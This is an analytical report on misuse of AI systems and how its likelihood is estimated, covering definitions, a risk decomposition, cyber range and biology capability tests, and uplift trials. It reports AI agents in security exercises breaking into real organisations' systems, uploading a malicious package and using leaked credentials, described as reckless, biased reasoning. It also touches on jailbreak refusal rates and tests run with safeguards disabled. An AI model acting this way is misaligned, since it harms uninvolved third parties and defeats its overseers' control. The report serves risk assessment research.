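# Misuse of AI systems: what counts as misuse and how its likelihood is estimated

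## What counts as misuse, and what a likelihood estimate must specify

Misuse of an AI system occurs when a person or group intentionally uses it to cause harm or break the law. Familiar examples are fraud with cloned voices, sexual images of real people made without their consent, break-ins to computer networks, and propaganda. Researchers also study uses for which there is much less evidence of actual harm, especially help with biological and chemical weapons. Security researchers use the term "threat actors" for the people, groups and states that attempt misuse, from school pupils to intelligence services.

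Estimates of how likely misuse is, and how much harm it will do, inform large decisions, including how openly a developer should release a model, how much regulation AI needs, and whether work on more capable models should stop (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024, *The PPOu Framework*). Goldstein and Sastry also thought it was often unclear whether public concern overstated or understated the danger. Part of the difficulty is that people who argue about "misuse" often have different events in mind.

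### Misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. In misuse, someone deliberately uses a system to cause harm. In a malfunction, the system fails to operate as its developer or user intended, and the failure produces wrong or harmful results. Systemic risks come from wide deployment across society and the economy, and can arise even when every system works and every user means well. The review's examples are disruption of the labour market and loss of human autonomy. (EU law uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale risks that come from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. A model that could help someone build a weapon may pose a systemic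 risk in the EU's sense and a misuse risk in the review's.)

The categories overlap, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a fraudster rewords a request until a chatbot trained to refuse it complies. The chatbot has malfunctioned by failing to refuse as its developer intended, but the fraudster is also misusing it. A likelihood estimate should count the event as misuse, because it cannot happen without someone who wants to cause harm, and the estimate depends partly on how many such people there are.

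### Hard cases

Intent separates misuse from the other categories, but it is not always easy to locate. AI agents, which use tools to carry out a series of actions, provided a clear example in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security exercises. The testers had asked the models to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security vendor's database. Another model attacked a real company that happened to have the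 same name as the fictional target.

The testers intended none of this. Anthropic first described the events as closer to operational failures. It revised that account in a later assessment, which added a fourth incident, and found two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. On that finding, the incidents are malfunctions, even if they look like crimes to the victims. The same applies to a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers deliberately gave the model internet access and it took unauthorised actions online. Their decision to give it access bears on how careful they were, but does not mean that anyone intended harm.

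If a person had pointed the agent at a real company, the same actions would be misuse, even if the person did nothing afterwards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes such intrusions, in which agents did the reconnaissance, break-in and theft, while people chose the targets and reviewed the results. An event can also be both misuse and malfunction, for example if a criminal's agent attacks ten times as many victims as the criminal asked for.

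Biology presents the opposite difficulty, since intent may exist where no outsider can see it. Anthropic reports five cases of working scientists whose research with Claude could have served medicine or weapons, but says, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The scientists themselves may not know what their work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Anthropic banned the accounts, in two of the cases for evading its regional restrictions, but a breach of terms of service is weak evidence of a wish to hurt anyone. Counting every such case as misuse will inflate the number of attempts, while dropping them all will exclude the actors skilled enough to disguise their purpose. It is probably most honest to leave the cases unresolved and give the figure both with and without them.

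With state surveillance, the purpose is often clear and the dispute is over whether it is harmful. According to Anthropic, a consultant to Mali's national security authorities used Claude to design a platform for intercepting communications on all of the country's mobile operators, and users linked to Chinese police and security bodies had it name private citizens for "control". These users may be acting within their own country's law, and would no doubt describe their aim as public order. Their work still meets the first half of the definition, because people whom the state tracks or coerces for their opinions are harmed even if local law permits it. An analyst who makes this value judgement should state it, since another who goes by legality alone will get a different count from the same facts.

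Whether copying a rival's model counts as misuse affects the totals more than any other classification. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The method is legitimate in itself, but Anthropic treats it as misuse when a laboratory does it covertly, at industrial scale and without permission, typically through fake accounts, stolen cards and stolen access keys. The fraud meets the law-breaking half of the definition, but the copying mainly harms the business of the developer, which is also the one classifying it. Anthropic also argues on safety grounds that its safeguards (the refusals, filters and account checks that make misuse harder) do not carry over into the copy. But none of the four kinds of misuse that Bengio and colleagues review covers copying, and there is a good practical reason to count it separately. Anthropic attributes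 more than 151 million exchanges over May to July 2026 to a single company, Alibaba. A network of deceptive dating apps in the same publication produced about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, so a total that combined the two would mostly measure copying.

Careless use falls outside the definition. Someone who passes on a chatbot's wrong medical advice without checking it may do harm, but did not intend to. Bengio and colleagues cover automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output without enough scrutiny, in their discussion of human autonomy.

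### "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" in the EU AI Act

European law instead bases misuse on a departure from a system's "intended purpose", which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The page defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as any use that departs from this purpose but that one could reasonably expect, given how people behave and how the system might interact with other systems, whether or not those use AI.

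The Act's phrase does not require intent to harm. Suppose an employer uses a tool sold for drafting job adverts to rank applicants. The employer may mean no harm, but the phrase still covers this use, unlike the intent-based definition, because it departs from the tool's stated purpose and the provider could have foreseen it. The phrase can even cover an unplanned interaction between two pieces of software. It is narrower than the intent-based definition in one respect, because it would exclude a deliberate attack so unusual that no provider could reasonably have foreseen it.

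The difference arises because the phrase defines which misuse a provider must anticipate. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the Act as obliging providers to anticipate such misuse and to apply measures that reflect the state of the art. Much of a provider's list of foreseeable misuses under the Act may therefore concern customers who misread the manual, which makes the list a poor guide to criminal use.

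### What an estimate has to fix

Even with the definition settled, "How likely is misuse?" is too vague to answer. Some misuse over the next year is certain, but misuse that kills a million people is probably very unlikely. An answerable question specifies the actor, the system, the action, the target, the harm, the period and the comparison. One such question is how much money fraudsters without technical training will take from people over 70 in Britain during 2027 by posing as relatives with a commercial voice-cloning service, and how much more that is than they would have taken by ordinary telephone calls. If the fraudsters instead use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, the developer can't monitor them, and the earlier answer no longer applies.

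Published figures on sexual deepfakes (AI-made sexual images or videos of real people) illustrate why a likelihood estimate must specify what it measures. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, a finding that 15% of UK adults report having seen deepfake pornography, and a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. The first figure measures the content of deepfake videos, the second measures exposure among viewers, and the third measures the share of people who report being victims. As cited, none is an annual rate or measures how many people make such images.

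A carefully specified scenario can still be the wrong one. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s, US government analysts worried that public source code for encryption would help the Soviets break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activity, including child sexual abuse material. Both the actor and the action were different, so even a well-judged probability for the Soviet scenario would not have helped with the criminal one.

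An estimate must also distinguish attempts, successes and serious harm, because a simple count of cases gives them equal weight. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region. The company caught the work at the pilot stage and found no evidence that the later stages had run against real targets. This was a definite attempt with partial technical success and no known harm. The same Anthropic publication also describes a suspected Russian espionage group stealing more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body.

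The comparison is the element that people most often leave out. Absolute risk is the risk of a harm by a given route, regardless of what would have happened otherwise. Marginal risk, as Bengio and colleagues define it, is how much releasing a model adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. The two can differ greatly. Goldstein and Sastry discuss a June 2023 exercise, by Soice and colleagues, in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The result drew attention from policymakers and the press, but the exercise did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary search engine, and Goldstein and Sastry judge that it supported no conclusion about marginal risk.

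A weakness of marginal risk is that it depends on the baseline. If each of ten successive models raises the expected harm from some crime by 10% over the model before it, each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after the tenth release the expected harm is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. Comparison with the previous model is suitable for a decision about a single release, but estimating AI's overall effect on a crime requires comparison with a world without AI.

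### The basic decomposition

Most quantitative estimates of misuse elaborate one product:

*expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

or, in symbols, H = N × a × p × h.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2,000 fraudsters use an AI tool and make 50 attempts each in a year. If 0.5% of those 100,000 attempts succeed, at $4,000 per victim, the expected loss is $2 million. Suppose also that without the tool 1,800 people would have made 30 attempts each, with a success rate of 0.4% and the same loss per victim. The expected loss would then have been $864,000. The absolute figure for AI-assisted fraud is therefore $2 million, and the marginal figure is $1,136,000. The largest change in any single term was a two-thirds increase in attempts per person, but the changes multiply, so the total is 2.3 times as large.

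The averages need care. Suppose that the 2,000 fraudsters are really 1,900 novices, who make 20 attempts each and succeed 0.1% of the time, and 100 professionals, who make 620 attempts each and succeed 0.75% of the time. There are still about 500 successes. But an analyst who averages the success rate over people instead of over attempts gets roughly 0.13%, and predicts about 130. The professionals are few, and they make most of the attempts. The remedy is to do the multiplication separately for each class of actor and add the results:

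H = Σ Nᵢ × aᵢ × pᵢ × hᵢ

where i runs over the classes. It also forces the analyst to admit which classes he or she knows nothing about.

For rare and very severe events, most readers want to know the chance that the event happens at all, which expected harm per year does not show. If there are n independent attempts in a year, each with probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten attempts at 1% each give 9.6%. Independence is a strong assumption, because a newly released model or a newly discovered way around a safeguard can raise the odds for every actor at the same time.

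Full risk models break p down into the steps of an attack and give a range for every term. Worst-case assessments keep the same structure but assume a capable actor, full access to the model and weak defences. In both, some terms are much easier to measure than others. Researchers can partly study p in a laboratory, but N depends on how many people want to commit the crime and would choose this tool for it, which cannot be measured by testing a model.

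### Three questions about a system and a use

In their PPOu framework, Goldstein and Sastry, of Georgetown University and the AI developer OpenAI, sort the available evidence by the uncertainty it removes. For a system X and a malicious use Y, they ask whether X can do Y (plausibility), how well X does it (performance), and whether people actually use X for Y (observed use). The framework can only assess uses that someone has already thought of, for instance by asking specialists or studying misuse of earlier technology.

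A single successful test is enough to show that a misuse is plausible. In these tests, experts act as hostile users, a practice known as red-teaming, and may retrain the model on the task or give it extra tools. Goldstein and Sastry would also count a near miss, because later improvements may close the gap. A failure does not rule out the misuse, since the testers may not have found the right approach. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem, and mention a finding that models did better when the prompt opened with "Take a deep breath". Even a successful test does not show whether a criminal would gain anything from the system.

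Performance covers quality, reliability, cost and ease of use, all measured against the alternatives. The methods include standard sets of test questions, experiments with people and models of an attacker's costs. In one field experiment that Goldstein and Sastry describe, Kreps and Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators' offices answered the machine-written letters only a few percent less often, so a campaign to fake public opinion in this way could plausibly get replies. The experiment could not establish whether anyone would run such a campaign or whether the offices would detect it. Performance tests generally leave open which actors will attempt misuse and how their attempts will fare against defences. Researchers cannot ethically find out by giving a new model to a propaganda agency and observing the results.

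Observed use is the direct evidence of misuse. Goldstein and Sastry recommend that investigators record the application, the actor and the frequency, because one person who asks once how to make a chemical weapon poses a different problem from dozens of groups that ask routinely. But people who misuse AI systems hide it, and the cases that are discovered may differ systematically from those that are not. Collecting more cases of the same kind does not correct this selection effect. Observed use this year also does not establish how much misuse will occur next year, when the models will be better and people who ignored the earlier ones may start using them.

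Plausibility tests help determine whether p in the decomposition is above zero. Performance tests help estimate how large p is. They also give evidence about cost and convenience, which affect how many people would find an attempt worthwhile. Observed use is the main source for N and a, though it covers only the part that somebody detected. It also gives some idea of h.

The framework dates from 2024 and, by its own account, mainly covers people using a system, with less on systems that act by themselves. That gap has grown more important. In most of the cyber operations described in Anthropic's 2026 publication, AI directly executed or orchestrated the work. When one instruction can set off thousands of intrusion attempts overnight, the number of attempts per actor no longer depends on anyone's working hours, and the analyst has to decide whether an "attempt" means the instruction or each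 resulting attack. The choice can move a and p by orders of magnitude in opposite directions, so estimates that use different definitions cannot be compared term by term.

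## Tests of what models can do without safeguards

Capability tests provide much of the evidence about p, the chance that an attempt at misuse succeeds. They usually measure what a model can do with its safeguards switched off. The tests differ mainly in how much of the real task the model has to do.

### Probing, question sets and simulated networks

Expert probing is a form of red-teaming in which a specialist, such as a virologist or a professional hacker, asks the model for help with a harmful task, follows up on weak answers and judges how much the answers would help someone with less training. Probing can reveal abilities that nobody thought to test for, but it is hard to repeat because two specialists will ask different questions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of models since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*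 describes a progression from "chat-based probing" to harder, more structured tests.

A question benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, so testers can compare models and track them over time. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes one that OpenAI built for biology. Scientists with doctorates wrote out laboratory procedures they had used themselves, choosing ones that nobody could find online because a model might have memorised a published procedure. They then added mistakes and wrote questions about what had gone wrong. Twelve experts answered one question on each of 52 procedures, and OpenAI used the 80th percentile of their scores as its expert baseline. A model's raw score means little without such a baseline, because expert scores vary between tests. On three other biology sets in the same study,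 the expert baselines were roughly 20%, 54% and 80%. Most of the questions are harmless stand-ins for steps towards a weapon, and only experiments with people can establish whether someone who has the right answers could do the laboratory work.

Tests of hacking can come closer to the real task, because hacking happens entirely on computers. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. Other tests isolate a single stage. ExploitBench, which appears in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives the model a known weakness and measures whether it can build a working attack from it. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model can find weaknesses itself. A cyber range is a complete simulated network in which the model must plan an attack, link dozens of steps across many machines and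 recover when a step fails.

Safeguards would distort most of these measurements. On one set of biology questions, OpenAI's released open-weight model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while a modified version that did answer scored above the expert baseline. The first score therefore gave no information about the model's knowledge, which is what matters if an actor bypasses the safeguards or downloads a model and removes them.

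Testers treat the score without safeguards as an upper bound on what an actor could get from the model. If the model can't do a task even without safeguards, the protected version shouldn't be able to help anyone do it, and an analyst can set the scenario aside for now. A pass supports a weaker conclusion. Wallace and colleagues say that a poor score on their hacking tests strongly suggests that a model lacks necessary skills, but a good score does not guarantee that it is dangerous.

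### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The Last Ones, a cyber range built by AISI, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

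AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so the rise from three to six on the first range is weak evidence of improvement on its own.

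On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder network than The Last Ones. According to the institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy had no route planted for an attacker to find, unlike The Last Ones, and its designers had worked through the likely threats and had its security reviewed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, after an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

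GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The five hours in the title is the time of the single fastest run, which cost $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs put the true success rate on this network above roughly 74%.

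The test departed from reality in several ways, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions.
- The network had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI considers that they effectively began as an intruder who already had a foothold.
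- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. That leaves an attacker fewer ways in, though also less to navigate.

Because of the setup error, the result is much better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get into one. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In that time the best result rose from 3 in 10 on a weakly defended network to 12 in 12 on a hardened one. The change is clearly large, but nobody can calculate a rate of change from it because AISI cannot say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is.

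To measure how fast models are improving, the institute uses a set of shorter tasks, each with a measured or estimated time that a human expert would need. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The test now has little room to measure further improvement, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. An estimate of misuse in 2027 that relies on test results from early 2026 probably uses a value of p that is already too low.

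### OpenAI's study of its open-weight models

The upper bound on a model's capabilities matters most for an open-weight release, because the developer cannot withdraw the files or restore the safeguards afterwards. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous a well-funded, technically skilled adversary could make them in biology and hacking.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that even the worst-case versions of gpt-oss were, on the whole, less capable than OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" risk level, which in biology means being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. SecureBio, an outside non-profit, ran its own tests and found the worst-case version about level with o3. In the hacking tests, no model in the study completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Compared with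 the open-weight models already available, gpt-oss might add a little biological capability, but on most of the biology tests another model already scored at or near its level. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI was assessing its own product, but its comparison overstated the risk that gpt-oss added. It tried to bring out the most harmful capabilities of gpt-oss but did not do the same for rival open-weight models, and so it underestimated them. This strengthens the finding that the marginal risk was small. The finding about absolute risk has held up less well as a guide to models in general. In 2025 every model that OpenAI had evaluated was clearly below its "High" level for hacking. Sixteen months later, according to Constantin, AISI judged that its Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's rating of both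 Astra models as "Critical", the level above. Wallace and colleagues had expected something like this, and warned that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued. They also cautioned that small marginal risks can add up over a series of releases.

### When the upper bound is too low

The argument for switching safeguards off assumes that testers have gotten the model to show everything it can do. They often haven't, which is the capability elicitation problem that Goldstein and Sastry describe.

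GPT-5.5's results clearly show how limiting the text a model may process can lead a test to understate its abilities. AISI sets such a limit on its shorter tasks to keep results comparable over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 was fully reliable on five of the six longest of these tasks. When AISI removed the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt. On the ranges, AISI allows up to 40 times as much text, and performance was still rising when the models reached that limit. The test setup may also partly explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy, since AISI notes that more time, a larger budget or different prompting might have changed the outcome.

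A test can also fail to reach the ability it was meant to measure. AISI designed Cooling Tower to test attacks on the systems that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the test gave almost no evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the test within weeks. That version was a different model, so its success was not a result of better elicitation, but it did show that April's failure was not an upper bound for every model called "Mythos Preview".

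A model's failure on a test is more reassuring if extra effort had stopped raising its score. In OpenAI's hacking tests, several further attempts to improve the worst-case model each added no more than four percentage points, which suggests that it was near its limit with the methods then known. Wallace and colleagues still say that they may have underestimated what the model could be made to do, because their data and tools were limited. People who download an open-weight model also have years to find better methods, while the developer had to decide within its release schedule.

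AISI describes Zero Energy as "a floor, not a ceiling" even though it ran the test under conditions that favoured the attacker. The result is a lower limit on the models' ability, since better methods might get more out of them, but it is closer to an upper limit on what a criminal would achieve with the same models today, with safeguards on and defenders watching. An analyst who uses it as a single number for p will understate the models' ability and overstate how much real conditions favour the attacker, with no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

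### From a passed test to a likely event

An ability that a model shows in a test leads to harm only if several other conditions hold, and the tests included few of those conditions.

| Condition | What the tests included |
|---|---|
| A willing actor | None. The testers chose the goals. |
| Access to the model | Full access, without safeguards, in the Zero Energy tests and OpenAI's study. This is realistic for a model that anyone can download, but much less so for GPT-6.2 Astra. |
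| A real target | None. All the networks were simulations, though Zero Energy followed many ordinary security practices. |
| Defenders | The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools. Zero Energy had automated controls but no security team. |
| Steps outside the computer | None. The biology benchmarks asked about laboratory work without anyone doing it, and no hacking test required the model to collect a ransom or sell stolen data. |
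| The risk of being caught | None. Setting off an alarm in The Last Ones carried no penalty, and Zero Energy could not show whether a model would escape notice. |

The probability that an actor gets access to a model's capabilities is hard to estimate, even with good figures on safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to drop its refusals), up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request were independent, an actor who needed one answer would have a 59% chance of getting it within ten tries, while one who needed ten answers in a row would have almost no chance. A long attack on a network needs far more than ten. But requests aren't independent, because a wording that works once may work again and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk.

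The best evidence on detection comes from the security firm Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion, against 51%. Those scores come from short, separate challenges, but they suggest that the models are better at breaking in than at staying hidden. If so, success against closely watched networks will rise more slowly than the range results imply. Repeated attempts also increase the risk of detection. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their worst-case model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. That might be acceptable to someone searching published code for weaknesses on a private machine, but so many failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

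Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", whereas AISI reports that the same model broke into a hardened network every time. The two testers evidently use "hardened" for different levels of defence. Test results differ even more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 94% on Irregular's simulated attacks but never solved Zero Energy. The meaning of "hardened" also matters for OpenAI's "Critical" rating, which OpenAI defines partly by a model's ability to carry out novel attacks on "hardened targets".

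Sceptics argue that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe, according to the research group Epoch AI. This is a fair objection to treating a passed test as a forecast, but it is weak evidence that the tests exaggerated the models' ability, because a catastrophe also requires someone who wants to cause one and can get the model to help. It also leaves open whether smaller intrusions became more common. The accidental break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in the summer show that at least some of the ability carries over from simulations to real networks.

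## Experiments that compare people with and without AI

Capability tests measure what a model can do without a person's help, but most misuse still needs someone who asks the right questions, notices wrong answers and does the work that the model can't do. Uplift experiments measure how much better, faster or more cheaply a person does a task with AI than with the other tools available. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, such experiments seemed necessary in biology by early 2025 because OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a beginner could use that kind of help to do laboratory work.

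### Why the control group matters

In a typical uplift experiment, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. One group gets AI and the internet, while the control group gets only the internet. Without random assignment, the results could reflect differences in skill or determination between people who choose to use AI and people who don't. The volunteers attempt a safe task that closely resembles the harmful one, such as producing a harmless virus. The difference in success rates between the groups estimates how much AI changes p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, for that kind of person and that task.

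To give the control group internet access without AI, researchers now have to block the AI-written summaries that search engines put above their results. The control group then uses a version of the internet that most people no longer use, which suits an estimate of AI's total effect on a crime. Anthropic likewise measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2023.

The 2023 classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had no control group. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes how three groups of three or four students without scientific training questioned a range of chatbots for an hour and then reported what they had learned. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots added. Soice and colleagues call it a qualitative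 exercise, not a rigorous experiment, but they still concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible once scientists had credibly identified some. They also say that published laboratory instructions were already detailed enough that the students had little need for a chatbot to explain them, which suggests that a group with only a search engine might have learned much of the same information.

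RAND, an American research organisation, added the missing comparison later in 2023. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 12 teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task. Four biologists and four security specialists then scored the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

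The teams with AI scored 3.30 on average and the teams without it scored 3.52, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough to serve as the basis for an effective attack. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023. The low scores support that conclusion better than the comparison does, because with so few teams, the reported statistics are compatible with AI doing anything from lowering scores by about 1.2 points to raising them by about 0.8. One of the two chatbots also refused many detailed questions, so the results reflect both the model and its safeguards.

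Differences between the teams mattered more than access to AI. Two extra teams with chatbots but little knowledge of biology produced two of the three worst plans. Another extra team, whose members specialised in getting around chatbots' refusals, produced the best plan, but judging by the chat logs, its success seems to have come from careful reading of the scientific literature rather than from the chatbot. This plan also skipped the judges' final round of discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. An experiment of this kind needs many more participants to separate the effect of AI from the differences between people.

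### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. The participants were 153 people in the Boston area with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, randomly assigned 77 of them to use both AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests.

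Over eight weeks the volunteers had 39 laboratory sessions of four hours each. They worked alone on five tasks that together imitate viral reverse genetics, which means producing a virus from its known genetic sequence:

- measuring small volumes of liquid accurately
- keeping human cells alive and growing
- assembling two pieces of DNA
- producing a virus, in this case a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy
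- measuring a quantity of RNA.

The researchers gave a goal for each task but no instructions, and the volunteers had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from. The main outcome, which Active Site had registered in advance, was completion of the three middle tasks, the core of the workflow.

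Four people in the AI group completed the core workflow (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Nine completions are too few to conclude that AI was useless or a slight hindrance, and two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the chance of completion to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

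The trial was too small because the tasks proved much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 45 completions in total. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the specialists and practised forecasters they surveyed were also too optimistic. Given the internet group's completion rate of 6.6%, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%. The trial would therefore probably have missed an effect that, all else being equal, nearly doubles the expected harm.

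Other results from the trial are more informative because they use more of the data. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In a statistical model of this progress, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

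Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in one model that allows for differences between tasks and between people, and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The main result has the same upper limit by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Still, the most reasonable reading of the trial is that these models gave beginners a modest advantage and probably did not triple their chances.

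### Bad advice or unskilled hands

One common explanation for the small effect is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn in the lab and that text conveys poorly. Some of the volunteers' responses are consistent with this. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

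RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, analyzed the volunteers' conversations and found that the models were frequently wrong and that tacit knowledge was therefore not the only barrier (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem in the DNA task, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents. The volunteers may also not have made full use of the models. Around 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although heavier users did no better at the cell task.

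Other SecureBio scientists, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), doubt that inexperience offers much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The internet group's results partly support their view. Researchers had expected the cell task to be difficult because its techniques normally pass from mentor to student, yet more than half of the beginners managed it without AI or a teacher. However, very few participants completed the whole core workflow, which is evidence against their view.

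How quickly the trial goes out of date depends on which explanation is correct. Better models may do little to make up for poor manual skill, but they can correct bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those the volunteers used. This does not show that the volunteers would have completed the workflow with the newer models, but it does make the 5.2% figure a poor guide to what a beginner could do with them.

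### Novices on computer-based biology tasks

An experiment with models of the same generation found a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve entirely on a computer. It was a collaboration between SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer programming and design tasks, each in only one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

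Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, a little more than threefold. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI-assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The 95% interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, excludes a small effect.

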